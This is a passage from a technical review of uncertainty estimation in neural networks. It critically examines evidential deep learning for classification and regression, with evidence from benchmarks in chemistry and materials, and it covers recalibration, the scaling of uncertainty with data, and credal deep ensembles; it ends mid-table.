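On the five-organ collection, evidential training had the lower ECE before both networks were scaled, and softmax had the lower ECE afterward. On the three-organ collection, evidential training had no advantage even before scaling. Softmax also did better in selective prediction on both collections. Evidential training's only other advantage was in detecting foreign images, in one of two tests, where its AUROC on fetal scans was 0.961 against 0.936 for softmax.

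This result is stronger evidence against evidential training than against the Dirichlet output. Song and colleagues applied a softmax to the evidential network's raw outputs to treat both networks alike, and never scored the Dirichlet mean. Their penalty also covers the true class, so at full weight it favours a mean confidence of about 0.18 even on clear images. A network trained with the 2018 penalty and scored on its Dirichlet mean could behave differently.

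Temperature scaling made calibration worse when the inputs changed, as it had on the corrupted ImageNet images. When Song and colleagues applied their largest evidential network to breast images from the other collection, the temperature fitted on the original images raised its ECE from 18.3% to 19.4%. The network was already badly calibrated there without scaling, so evidential training had not solved the problem either.

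Some papers also change what ECE measures. *Multi-view Random-set Learning* (2026) replaces the top probability with one minus the uncertainty as the confidence of eight baselines. For a standard evidential network, this is one minus the vacuity. With evidence (90, 0, 0), the top probability is 0.978 and one minus the vacuity is 0.968. For the toss-up with evidence (30, 30, 0), they are 0.49 and 0.95. If a network is right on half of such images, the same predictions would give an ECE of about 1% using the top probability and 45% using one minus the vacuity.

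## Deep evidential regression

In regression, a network predicts a number, such as the distance to an object or the energy of a molecule, instead of a class. *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2020) adapted the evidential approach to this task. One pass through one network gives a prediction, an interval around it, and separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The interval is often usable, at least after recalibration. The two uncertainty estimates are much harder to defend, because the likelihood used in training does not determine them.

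### From four outputs to an interval

In an older method, mean-variance estimation, the network outputs the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of a Gaussian for each input. The variance represents noise in the outcome, but nothing in the output expresses doubt about $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ themselves. Amini and colleagues therefore use a distribution over both:

$$\sigma^2 \sim \Gamma^{-1}(\alpha,\beta), \qquad \mu \mid \sigma^2 \sim \mathcal N(\gamma,\ \sigma^2/\nu).$$

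This is the normal-inverse-gamma distribution, which has the role here that the Dirichlet has in classification. The network outputs its four parameters. The prediction is $\gamma$, and $\beta$ sets the scale of the noise. The other two work as pseudocounts, $\nu$ for evidence about the mean and $\alpha$ for evidence about the variance. The expected noise variance serves as the aleatoric uncertainty $V_{\text{al}}$, and the variance of $\mu$ as the epistemic uncertainty $V_{\text{ep}}$:

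$$V_{\text{al}} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad V_{\text{ep}} = \frac{V_{\text{al}}}{\nu}.$$

Dividing by $\nu$ makes sense because the average of $\nu$ noisy measurements has a variance $\nu$ times smaller than a single measurement.

Averaging the Gaussian over all values of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ gives the prediction for the outcome $y$, a Student-t distribution. This is a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian:

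$$p(y) = \text{St}\!\left(y;\ \gamma,\ \frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\nu\alpha},\ 2\alpha\right).$$

The second entry is the squared width and the third controls the tails. For example, with $\alpha=2$ and a width of 1, the 90% interval is $\gamma \pm 2.13$.

The loss for one training example is

$$\mathcal L = -\log p(y) + \lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha).$$

The first term is the log loss of the Student-t, and the second penalizes evidence, weighted by the size of the error. Sensoy and colleagues could penalize the distance from a flat Dirichlet, but the equivalent distance from a normal-inverse-gamma distribution with zero evidence is undefined. Regression also has no wrong classes whose evidence could be penalized. The developer chooses $\lambda$, and Amini and colleagues used 0.01 for a toy curve and 0.1 for images. On the toy curve, lowering $\lambda$ shrank the epistemic uncertainty outside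 the training range towards zero.

### Calibration for intervals

A regression model is calibrated when its intervals contain the outcome as often as their stated level says. If $I_p(X)$ is the interval of level $p$ for input $X$, then

$$P\bigl(Y \in I_p(X)\bigr) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

About 90% of outcomes should fall inside a model's 90% intervals, and about half inside its 50% intervals. To check this, researchers compute the share of outcomes inside the intervals at many levels and plot it against the stated level. This calibration curve follows the diagonal for a perfectly calibrated model and falls below it for an overconfident one. The miscalibration area is the area between the curve and the diagonal, and it ranges from 0 to 0.5 for intervals centred on the prediction.

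The measure has the same weakness as ECE, since a model that gives every prediction the same interval width can score perfectly. *Graph Neural Network Interatomic Potential Ensembles with Calibrated Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2023) describes a second check, which sorts predictions into bins by predicted uncertainty and compares that uncertainty with the actual error in each bin. This detects models whose intervals are too wide on easy inputs and too narrow on hard ones. Log loss also works for regression, as does the interval score, a proper scoring rule that adds the width of each interval to a penalty for outcomes outside it.

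### Benchmarks and depth estimation

Amini and colleagues first tested nine small datasets, such as Boston house prices, with 20 random splits each. Evidential regression had the best log loss, or statistically tied for it, on all nine. It scored 2.63 on the protein dataset, against 2.83 for ensembles and 2.89 for dropout, and 2.35 on the Boston data, against 2.41 and 2.46. The baseline figures came from earlier papers that used the same procedure. Dropout made more accurate predictions on some datasets. On the concrete data, its root-mean-square error was 5.23, against 5.85 for evidential regression. Some of evidential regression's lead in log loss may come from the heavy tails of the Student-t distribution, which reduce the penalty for large errors.

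The larger test was depth estimation, in which a network predicts the depth of every pixel in a photograph of a room. Amini and colleagues trained on more than 27,000 images and measured the error of each method's calibration curve. Evidential regression had an error of 0.033, the ensemble 0.048 and dropout 0.126. The order was different for log loss. Dropout with five passes averaged −1.23, evidential regression −1.13 and an ensemble of five −1.08, but each figure varied by about 0.3.

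The baselines in this test were also at a disadvantage. Their networks output only a depth, so their only measure of uncertainty was the disagreement between members or passes, which was not fitted to the errors during training, whereas the evidential network learned its width from the errors through the log loss. A fairer baseline would have given each ensemble member a variance output too.

### One prediction, many splits

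Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* that a Student-t has three parameters, while the network outputs four. The likelihood depends on $\beta$ and $\nu$ only through $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$, so pairs with the same value of this quantity give the same Student-t and fit the data equally well. The table shows three such pairs for $\alpha=2$, all with a width of 1. Its last column gives the share of outcomes that would fall inside Gaussian 90% intervals built from the epistemic variance alone if the shared Student-t were exactly right.

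| $\beta$ | $\nu$ | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Penalty per unit of error | Outcomes inside "90%" epistemic interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.818 | 10 | 1.82 | 0.18 | 22 | 48% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 | 82% |
| 0.182 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.82 | 2.2 | 91% |

The total variance is 2 in every row. Data can therefore determine the total and the interval, but not how the total divides between noise and ignorance. The epistemic variance is 1 in the second row and about 1.8 in the third, though no observation could distinguish the two networks.

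The rows differ only in the penalty, which is lower when $\nu$ is smaller. For any example with nonzero error, the loss keeps falling as $\nu$ approaches zero and $\beta$ shrinks to keep the width constant. Fully minimizing the loss would therefore attribute all the variance to ignorance, however much data the network was trained on.

Training usually stops well before that point, so the split depends on the course of training. The penalty lowers $\nu$ in proportion to the current error, and Meinert and colleagues found that the errors in the first few passes mostly determine its final value. Inputs that the network is slow to fit get a small $\nu$ and a large epistemic variance. A large value is a reasonable warning sign, but the number can't be interpreted as a variance.

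They demonstrated this on Amini and colleagues' toy problem, which has 1,000 points from the curve $y=x^3$ between −4 and 4, with noise of standard deviation 3. Over 50 training runs, the width of the Student-t was close to 3, as it should be, but the aleatoric standard deviation peaked at about 0.7. With $\alpha$ near 2, as in these runs, the formulas attribute at least 97% of the variance to epistemic uncertainty, although nearly all of it was noise. The networks still gave high epistemic uncertainty outside the training range, as intended. The cubic shape may contribute to this, because a network whose predictions start near zero has its largest errors at the ends of the training range, and low values of $\nu$ there could carry over to inputs beyond it.

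Meinert and colleagues also reran the depth experiment with the original code, which computes the calibration curve from a Gaussian whose standard deviation is the epistemic uncertainty alone. If the method separated epistemic uncertainty from noise correctly, these intervals should be too narrow wherever noise matters. They were well calibrated because the epistemic uncertainty was nearly equal to the full width of the Student-t. A plain mean-variance network, which has no evidential distribution, was also well calibrated after 26,000 training steps. After 45,000 steps its calibration was worse, but its uncertainty was better at separating out-of-distribution images. The good calibration on depth images thus seems to come more from fitting a width to the errors, and from when training stopped, than from the evidential distribution.

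To address this, they propose using the Student-t width to measure noise and $1/\sqrt{\nu}$ as a relative measure of epistemic uncertainty, and dividing the error in the penalty by the width. On a synthetic problem with ten times more noise on one side of a narrow peak, a simplified loss based on these ideas kept the noise from affecting the epistemic estimate. On the depth images, however, the new epistemic measure was less useful than the old one. They concede that they cannot fix the underlying problem, and suspect a general limit on learning second-order predictions from a loss alone.

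Small evidence may also interfere with learning. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) shows that the gradient shrinks to zero for examples in a region of high uncertainty, so the network stops learning from them. The paper adds a term to the loss to prevent this.

### Tests on molecules and materials

Chemists have adopted evidential regression because their reference data is hard to obtain. A network can replace a slow quantum-mechanical calculation, and a good uncertainty estimate shows which cases still need the full calculation. Ensembles are the usual alternative, and *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) calls them a strong practical baseline.

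*Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* (Tan, Urata and colleagues, 2023) compared the methods on networks that predict the forces between atoms. On small molecules similar to the training data, evidential regression ranked the errors better than an ensemble of five networks, and it scored best on every measure except miscalibration area. Its uncertainties spanned eight orders of magnitude because $\nu$, $\beta$ and the learned part of $\alpha$ shrank towards zero during training, much as would be expected from the argument of Meinert and colleagues.

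The second dataset was harder. The networks trained on 78 low-energy shapes of the ammonia molecule and were tested on shapes with up to twenty times the energy. In simulations driven by the networks, 50% of runs stayed physically stable with the ensemble and 42% with evidential regression. The simulations didn't use the uncertainty estimates, so that gap reflects the quality of the predicted forces. Tan and colleagues then used each method's uncertainty to choose new training shapes. After two rounds, only the ensemble gave an accurate energy barrier for the molecule turning inside out. They concluded that evidential regression was not the best choice on any of their three datasets, though the ensemble took about five times the computation.

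Gruich, Madhavan and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable verdict in *Clarifying Trust of Materials Property Predictions using Neural Networks*. They predicted how strongly molecules stick to catalyst surfaces, using about 460,000 training and 25,000 test examples. All three methods were overconfident at first. The researchers then multiplied each method's uncertainties by one constant, which is the regression counterpart of temperature scaling.

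| Method | Miscalibration area before | Interval score before | Interval score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-fold ensemble | 0.38 | 5.31 | 2.91 |
| Dropout, 1,000 passes | 0.20 | 4.13 | 3.47 |
| Evidential regression | 0.34 | 3.90 | 3.55 |

Lower is better throughout. Evidential regression had the best interval score before rescaling and the worst afterwards. Song and colleagues found a similar reversal for classifiers. Gruich and colleagues still judged evidential regression the most trustworthy method after recalibration, mainly for its accuracy and for how widely its uncertainties varied between inputs. The review *Uncertainty Quantification for In Silico Chemistry* repeats that judgment, but the interval scores contradict it.

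Changing the penalty weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.2 steadily altered the evidential network's calibration, while the average prediction error moved by less than half a percent. This would be expected if the penalty, rather than the data, sets the epistemic variance, which was the only part of the predicted uncertainty used in the study. The recalibrated network was well calibrated over the whole test set, but not on the predictions a chemist would act on. In a trial search for catalysts, it selected 15 candidates with very small uncertainties. Intervals of three standard deviations should contain 99.7% of true values, but only 6 of the 15 intervals contained the true value.

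The most recent comparison, *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), again found intervals that were too narrow. On datasets where similar molecules have similar properties, the 90% intervals of plain evidential networks contained between 41% and 81% of outcomes. Ensembles of five predicted more accurately on the large datasets of this kind, but on the smallest, with 272 training molecules, their error was 69% higher than the evidential network's. The choice of loss may explain part of this gap, because averaging alone rarely raises error this much and the ensemble members were trained on squared error instead of the evidential loss. In *Combining Bayesian and Evidential Uncertainty Quantification for Improved Bioactivity Modeling*, Khalil, Schweighofer and colleagues build hybrids of evidential learning with ensembles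 or dropout.

### Recalibrating the total

Garain, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Calibration in Molecular Machine Learning*, studied what recalibration can correct. They used one evidential network and an ensemble of eight networks to predict the spatial extent of the electron cloud for molecules in QM9, a collection of about 130,000 small molecules. Both were underconfident, with calibration errors of 0.25 for the evidential network and 0.27 for the ensemble. The evidential network's raw uncertainties averaged 19.05, compared with 3.28 for the ensemble.

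Isotonic regression then reduced the calibration errors to 0.00 and 0.01. It uses held-out data to fit a non-decreasing curve from predicted uncertainty to actual error, which corrects the scale without reversing the order of any two predictions. Multiplying the predicted uncertainties by a single constant worked about as well.

Before recalibration, none of the 13,083 test molecules had an evidential uncertainty small enough to put the error below 1 at two standard deviations. Afterwards 3,307 did, and only 86 of them (2.6%) had larger errors, compared with about 12% expected in a random selection. The same rule selected just 37 molecules when applied to the recalibrated ensemble. Garain and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, and another choice could have narrowed the gap between the two methods, but the test shows that a single evidential network can separate reliable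 predictions from doubtful ones.

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also failed on QM9, in the opposite direction from the toy problem. The evidential network labelled most of its uncertainty aleatoric, although the QM9 values come from a fixed calculation and contain no random noise. Garain and colleagues therefore rely only on the total variance. Recalibration cannot correct the split, because it is fitted to errors that aren't labelled as due to ignorance or noise.

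Recalibration also depends on new inputs resembling the held-out data. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) fitted isotonic curves to ensembles on familiar atomic systems and applied them to unfamiliar ones. For the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty, the average relative gap between stated and actual error across bins fell from 2.02 to 0.44. For total uncertainty, the gap fell from 0.391 to 0.330 with one training method but rose from 0.319 to 0.508 with another. The curves also transferred poorly to higher energies. An evidential network would probably face the same difficulty, since its recalibration curve is also fitted to the size of errors on familiar cases.

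## Does evidential uncertainty shrink as data grow?

Recalibration can correct the scale of an uncertainty estimate, but epistemic uncertainty should also shrink with more data, so a network trained on a hundred times as many examples should return a much narrower distribution. The usual evidential losses do not produce this behaviour, even in theory.

Someone who starts with a flat distribution over a coin's bias and sees $h$ heads and $t$ tails should, by Bayes' rule, end with a beta distribution with parameters $1+h$ and $1+t$. The standard deviation of that distribution is 0.131 after 7 heads in 10 tosses and 0.014 after 700 heads in 1,000. Evidential networks treat evidence as counts like these, so the spread of their predicted distributions should narrow in the same way.

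Training, however, minimizes a loss averaged over examples. Suppose one kind of input appears $N$ times, with class $k$ in a share $f_k$ of cases, and the network is flexible enough to give this input any output. The average loss on this input is $\sum_k f_k L(Q,k)$, where $L(Q,k)$ is the loss for the distribution $Q$ when the label is $k$. This average does not contain $N$, so seven heads in 10 tosses and 700 in 1,000 have the same best $Q$ under any loss that the developer doesn't change with the amount of data. Which $Q$ is best depends on how the loss uses $Q$.

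### Losses that score only the mean

Some losses average the distribution into a single prediction and score that:

$$L(Q,k) = -\log \mathbb E_{p\sim Q}[p_k] = -\log m_k.$$

This loss, like ECE, depends only on the mean, so it is the same for Dirichlet parameters of $(7,3)$ and $(700,300)$. Fitting the data therefore does not determine the spread, which depends on the random initialization and the course of training. Jürgens and colleagues prove this for the Dirichlet and for the normal-inverse-gamma distribution used in evidential regression. The plug-in losses that Hayta and colleagues proposed in 2026 also score only the mean, so any information in the spread must come from the penalty or the output function.

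For counts, by contrast, such as the number of calls in an hour, the network outputs a gamma distribution over the rate of a Poisson distribution. Averaging over the rate gives a negative binomial distribution, and every gamma gives a different one, so the data can determine the gamma's spread. But Jürgens and colleagues point out that training then selects the gamma that best fits the counts, and its spread need not reflect how much data there was. A negative binomial varies more than a Poisson with the same mean, and the gamma's spread accounts for the excess. If call rates vary for reasons that the inputs don't capture, the gamma stays wide however many hours the training data cover.

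### Losses averaged over the distribution

EDL and posterior networks score each probability vector separately and then average the scores. With $\ell$ for an ordinary loss such as the Brier score, the average over the labels becomes

$$\sum_k f_k\,\mathbb E_{p\sim Q}[\ell(p,k)] = \int r(p)\,dQ(p), \qquad r(p)=\sum_k f_k\,\ell(p,k).$$

This is an average of $r$ weighted by $Q$, so it is linear in $Q$. No average can be lower than the smallest value of $r$, so the best $Q$ puts all its weight on the vector where $r$ is smallest. For a proper scoring rule, that vector is the observed frequencies. For example, after one coin toss that lands heads, the best $Q$ is a point mass on a coin that always lands heads.

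Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, proved this for independent tosses of one coin. They required that the expected uncertainty never rise with another toss, that it fall at some point, and that the distribution converge to a point mass at the coin's true bias. Minimising an averaged loss without a penalty violates the second requirement, because the uncertainty is zero from the start. Jürgens and colleagues extended the point-mass result to networks with inputs, and to regression and counts.

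### The penalty sets the spread

Developers prevent the collapse with a penalty for departing from the flat distribution $Q_0$. For the log loss and a penalty weight $\lambda$, the two terms combine into one:

$$-\sum_k f_k\,\mathbb E_Q[\log p_k] + \lambda\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0) = \lambda\,\text{KL}\bigl(Q\,\|\,\text{Dir}(1+f_1/\lambda,\dots,1+f_K/\lambda)\bigr) + \text{constant}.$$

The best output is therefore a Dirichlet with total evidence $1/\lambda$, whatever the number of examples. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) derived this fixed target. They also showed that belief matching, posterior networks and a later version of prior networks share it on familiar data, despite their different motivations. For a coin that lands heads in 70% of tosses, the formulas give these standard deviations.

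| Tosses | Bayes' rule | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0.01$ | $\lambda = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.131 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.131 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.131 | 0.045 | 0.005 |

The evidential columns agree with Bayes' rule only where $\lambda = 1/N$. In Bayesian inference the prior counts once for the whole dataset, so its influence fades as data grow, but this penalty counts once for every example. Bengs and colleagues considered reducing the weight as data accumulate, but objected that the developer would then be controlling the uncertainty from outside. In a network, there is also no single weight that suits every input, because some inputs have thousands of similar training examples and others have three.

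The reported aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the weight $\lambda$. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, but even after unlimited tosses, the average entropy under the best Dirichlet is 0.99 bits for $\lambda=0.01$ and 0.80 bits for $\lambda=1$.

Shen and colleagues fit the 2018 loss into their scheme by treating its penalty as covering all classes. The original penalty leaves out the evidence for the true class, so their formula for the target does not apply exactly to the 2018 loss. The best output still doesn't depend on $N$, because the original penalty is also applied once per example.

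They also found errors in two of the three proofs from 2022. Bengs and colleagues had taken the entropy of a point mass to be zero, but the penalty uses continuous entropy, which is minus infinity for a point mass. Their claim that a very small penalty still leads to a point mass is therefore false. Their claim that a large penalty prevents convergence to the truth holds for every positive penalty weight, not just large ones.

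The simulation in the 2022 paper seems to contradict this. With a fair coin and a weight of 0.1, the entropy of the best distribution fell from 7.4 bits after 10 tosses to 1.6 bits after 100,000, although the paper concludes that uncertainty does not decrease with sample size. The reported entropies depend almost entirely on the ratio of the weight to the number of tosses. For example, a weight of 0.1 with 100 tosses gives 6.53 bits, and so does a weight of 10 with 10,000 tosses. This pattern would arise if the simulation applied the penalty once to the whole sample, as Bayesian inference does, instead of once per toss, as in the paper's formula. So the falling entropies are probably not evidence that uncertainty shrinks with more data under the usual evidential losses.

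### A single label cannot reveal a belief

These results concern particular losses, so a better loss might still exist. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that there seems to be none, for classification or regression. They looked for a loss that rewards honest beliefs about probabilities, as a proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities. Since there is no true second-order distribution to compare with, they take the learner's own belief $Q$ as the standard. If the learner reports $\hat Q$, the expected loss is

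$$\mathbb E_{p\sim Q}\,\mathbb E_{Y\sim p}\bigl[L(\hat Q,Y)\bigr] = \sum_k m_k\,L(\hat Q,k),$$

where $m$ is the mean of $Q$. The belief affects the expected loss only through its mean. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who considers every bias equally likely have the same mean, so any report has the same expected loss for both. No loss can make honesty the only best choice for each of them. A loss on the mean avoids penalizing honesty, but it is equally good for every other report with the same mean.

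The argument depends on the loss comparing one prediction with one outcome. Two tosses of the same coin agree with probability 1/2 if the coin is known to be fair, and with probability 2/3 if every bias is equally likely. A loss that scored pairs of outcomes could therefore distinguish the two beliefs, but most training images have only one label.

Shen and colleagues object that the result applies narrowly, because evidential methods minimize a divergence from a target distribution instead of a loss of this form. The objection holds when the developer constructs the target from several trained networks. It does not hold for the usual evidential losses. Their target for each example depends only on the label, so the divergence is itself a loss comparing one prediction with one outcome.

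### A reference from resampled training sets

Jürgens and colleagues propose a reference distribution for measuring how wrong a spread is. They repeatedly draw a fresh training set of $N$ examples, train an ordinary network on it, and record the predicted probabilities for an input $x$. The distribution of these predictions shows how much they depend on the particular sample. For the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the reference has a standard deviation of 0.145 after 10 tosses and 0.0145 after 1,000, close to the values from Bayes' rule.

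They don't regard the reference as the true epistemic uncertainty, because it depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimizer. It can also be too narrow, since a network that makes the same mistake on every training set has a narrow reference around the wrong answer. But it changes with sample size in the right way, and it lets them compare an evidential network with an ordinary network of the same design.

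Drawing fresh training sets requires a known data distribution, so Jürgens and colleagues used simulations. In the classification task, the probability of the positive class was $0.5+0.4\sin(2\pi x)$. The training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, while the test inputs ran up to 1, so half of the test range had no training data. For training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples, they trained 100 ordinary networks on resampled data to obtain the reference. They compared the reference's 95% bounds with those of evidential networks.

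Without a penalty, the averaged loss gave very narrow bounds, as the theory predicts. A penalty weight of 0.01 widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there was no data. A good match was unlikely because the target is fixed. A weight of 0.01 corresponds to total evidence of 100, which gives bounds of about ±0.10 where the true probability is 0.5, whether the network has 100 training examples or 1,000. The reference bounds should narrow roughly threefold over that range. The loss on the mean gave wide bounds in the plotted run, but other runs on the same data looked very different.

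Jürgens and colleagues also measured the distance between each evidential distribution and the reference for six penalty weights from 0 to 0.5. The distance remained relatively large both inside and outside the range of the training data, and no weight eliminated it. In a longer experiment, they trained 40 networks from different random starts on the same 1,000 examples. With the averaged loss and no penalty, the evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data; adding the penalty slowed this growth. With the loss on the mean, the evidence varied widely between runs, and the penalty reduced this variation.

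They interpret the weight as an "uncertainty budget". Minimizing the loss plus a weighted penalty is equivalent to minimizing the loss under a limit on the total penalty across the training examples, and the weight determines the limit. The developer therefore chooses the overall amount of epistemic uncertainty before training. Their theorem is weaker than this interpretation. It proves only that for any source of data, there is some weight and some input where the evidential distribution differs from the reference, so a well-chosen weight might still match it. The dependence on $N$ is the stronger objection, because a weight that fits 100 examples will not fit 1,000.

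The regression simulation used the cubic curve from Amini and colleagues, again with 100, 500 and 1,000 points. The evidential networks predicted the mean about as well as the reference networks but did not match their uncertainty about it. With the averaged loss, the distribution of the mean shrank towards a point, and the penalty did not bring it closer to the reference. Jürgens and colleagues offer theory for counts but no simulation.

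### Flat uncertainty on real images, and a remedy

Shen and colleagues checked the prediction on real images by training evidential classifiers on samples of increasing size. Test accuracy rose, but the average mutual information hardly changed.

They then varied the penalty weight on CIFAR-10 from 0.1 down to 0.0001. Detection of foreign images was best at the smallest weights, where the target amounts to 10,000 observations of every training image. The setting that best separates foreign from familiar images therefore also exaggerates confidence on familiar images the most. Shen and colleagues compare the networks to energy-based OOD detectors, which are built by training a classifier's total output to be large on familiar inputs and small on foreign ones. Detection was about as good when they replaced the evidential loss with a simple squared error on the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters.

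Their diagnosis is that evidential training uses a single network and ignores how the network would change with different data. Their remedy, Bootstrap Distillation, puts this variation back:

1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training data, each with 80% of the examples.
2. Train an ordinary classifier on each subset.
3. Train one network to output, for each input, the Dirichlet that best fits the 100 predictions.

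The fitted Dirichlet is narrow where the classifiers agree. More data should make them agree on familiar images, and the uncertainty did fall steadily in the experiments as the training set grew. The method requires training 101 networks, although prediction still takes one pass through a single network.

The gain in detecting images from other datasets depends on the task. For CIFAR-10, with mutual information as the score, the average AUROC over four other datasets was 0.949 for Bootstrap Distillation, 0.943 for belief matching and 0.929 for EDL. Differences were larger on the harder CIFAR-100, where an older method that distills an ordinary ensemble averaged 0.757 and EDL averaged 0.669. Distillation alone does not ensure a gain, since a version that distills dropout predictions averaged only 0.588.

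The remedy corrects the trend in the uncertainty but not necessarily its size. Any two subsets share most of their examples, so their classifiers agree more than classifiers trained on independent data would. For a simple average, such as the frequency of heads, the spread across 80% subsets is half the spread across fresh samples of full size. Different random starts can add variation between networks, but this may not exactly offset the reduction from shared examples.

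### Ensembles and dropout break the trend too

Other networks also have this problem. Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether the epistemic uncertainty of Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and EDL falls with more data and rises with a larger model, as it should. They trained networks with two hidden layers on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, using between 0.5% and 100% of the training data and layers of increasing width. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, the inputs were features from a pretrained network. The table shows how often mutual information fell when they moved to the next larger training set or the next smaller model. The last column shows an ensemble they designed.

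| Change | Images | Dropout | EDL | Deep ensemble | Conflictual ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More data | MNIST | 100% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| More data | SVHN | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% |
| More data | CIFAR-10 | 77% | 92% | 42% | 98% |
| Smaller model | MNIST | 0% | 6% | 0% | 96% |
| Smaller model | SVHN | 0% | 15% | 17% | 98% |
| Smaller model | CIFAR-10 | 12% | 6% | 15% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's uncertainty rose with more data more often than it fell. Fellaji and colleagues prove that mutual information computed from the exact Bayesian posterior never rises, on average, as independent examples are added. They therefore attribute the problem to the approximate posterior rather than to mutual information itself. A better approximation may fix dropout and ensembles, but the usual evidential losses fail even when training minimizes them exactly.

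EDL's figures of about 90% for more data can be consistent with the flat uncertainty that Shen and colleagues found, because the percentages count only the direction of each change. Mutual information can fall a little while the total evidence stays constant. With ten classes and total evidence of 100, mutual information is 0.058 bits if the evidence is spread evenly and 0.050 bits if it all supports one class. As a network learns to classify, its predictions move from evenly spread evidence towards evidence for one class. Small training sets may also leave a network far from the minimum of its loss.

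The results for model size are harder to interpret. A larger model can represent more functions, so its posterior should be more spread out, and Fellaji and colleagues show that this holds exactly for a simple linear model. For neural networks, they prove only a comparison with an average over many smaller models, which they admit has little bearing on a choice between two given models. Larger networks might instead reach more similar solutions, so the failures with more data are more serious than those with larger models.

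Their remedy is the conflictual ensemble, in which each member slightly favours a different class. For the member assigned to class $c$, the loss is

$$-\sum_{(x,y)}\bigl[\log p_y(x) + \lambda \log p_c(x)\bigr], \qquad \lambda = 0.05.$$

This has the same effect as adding one false example of class $c$ for every 20 real ones. With little data, the members disagree because of their different biases, and they disagree less as real examples are added. Averaged over all dataset and model sizes, the Brier score on CIFAR-10 was 0.528, against 0.589 for the plain ensemble and 0.540 for EDL.

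However, the number of false examples grows with the number of real ones. When a perfectly clear image does not belong to a member's own class, that member's loss is lowest when it gives its own class a probability of about 0.048. With ten members and ten classes, the mutual information is then 0.14 bits, however large the training set. The conflictual ensemble follows the expected trend over the sizes tested, but $\lambda$ keeps its uncertainty above a minimum, much as the penalty weight does for an evidential network.

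### What the ranking is good for

Jürgens and colleagues partly defend evidential networks on the grounds that OOD detection and similar tasks need only a ranking. They suggest that the scores may act as estimates of how dense the training data are around an input, but they call for more research on this.

This defence is sound, but any useful ranking must arise where the network falls short of the loss minimum, for example on images whose features it has rarely seen. At the minimum of the log-loss formula, every training input has the same total evidence, so the total cannot rank one familiar input above another. Whether useful differences arise depends on the features. Shen and colleagues trained belief matching on simple two-dimensional data, and its uncertainty did not separate familiar regions from unfamiliar ones. In a posterior network with two-dimensional features, unfamiliar images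 fell in the same region as familiar ones, so the network's density estimates could not distinguish them.

Ranking cases by uncertainty is enough to choose which 100 images to send to an expert, or which 5% of cases to leave unanswered. A fixed threshold also requires the uncertainty values themselves to be meaningful. Suppose a hospital plans to collect labelled scans until the average epistemic uncertainty falls below some value. If it uses an evidential network whose spread depends on $\lambda$, it might stop immediately or never stop because of how $\lambda$ was set, which has nothing to do with its scans. Comparing the uncertainty of two networks trained on different amounts of data is unreliable for the same reason.

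Better formulas for uncertainty do not solve this problem. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) derives measures suited to the task by splitting the expected loss into a part that no forecaster can avoid and a part due to imperfect knowledge. Averaging the second part over a second-order distribution gives mutual information for the log loss and a variance for the Brier score. This helps developers choose a score that fits the decision, but the calculation starts from the network's second-order distribution. If the penalty weight determined the spread of that distribution, it also determines the result.

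## Credal deep ensembles

As with evidential networks, the label of a training image does not indicate how wide a credal network's set of plausible probabilities should be. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, proposed learning the width from the images with the highest training loss. Their credal deep ensembles had higher accuracy, lower ECE and better OOD detection than ordinary deep ensembles. But the ECE result depends on how the tester converts an interval to a single probability, and later experiments, some by the same researchers, found that the intervals can shrink to almost nothing.

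### From two outputs per class to an interval

Instead of one logit for each class, the new network, a CreNet, outputs two numbers, a midpoint $m_k$ and a half-width $h_k$ that cannot be negative. The score for class $k$ then ranges from $m_k-h_k$ to $m_k+h_k$. Applying the softmax to all the lower ends and then to all the upper ends does not give valid probability intervals. With lower ends $(-1,0,1)$ and upper ends $(0,1,3)$, the first class would get a lower bound of 0.09 and an upper bound of 0.04, because the third class's score rises the most and takes probability from the others. CreNets use an interval softmax instead:

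$$L_k=\frac{e^{m_k-h_k}}{e^{m_k-h_k}+\sum_{j\ne k}e^{m_j}}, \qquad U_k=\frac{e^{m_k+h_k}}{e^{m_k+h_k}+\sum_{j\ne k}e^{m_j}}.$$

Each class's probability bounds come from moving its score to either end of its range while the other scores stay at their midpoints. The softmax of the midpoints therefore lies between the bounds, so the box credal set is never empty. Some bounds may still be unattainable within the set, such as those of the second class in this example.

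| Class | Midpoint | Half-width | Softmax of midpoints | Interval | Reachable interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
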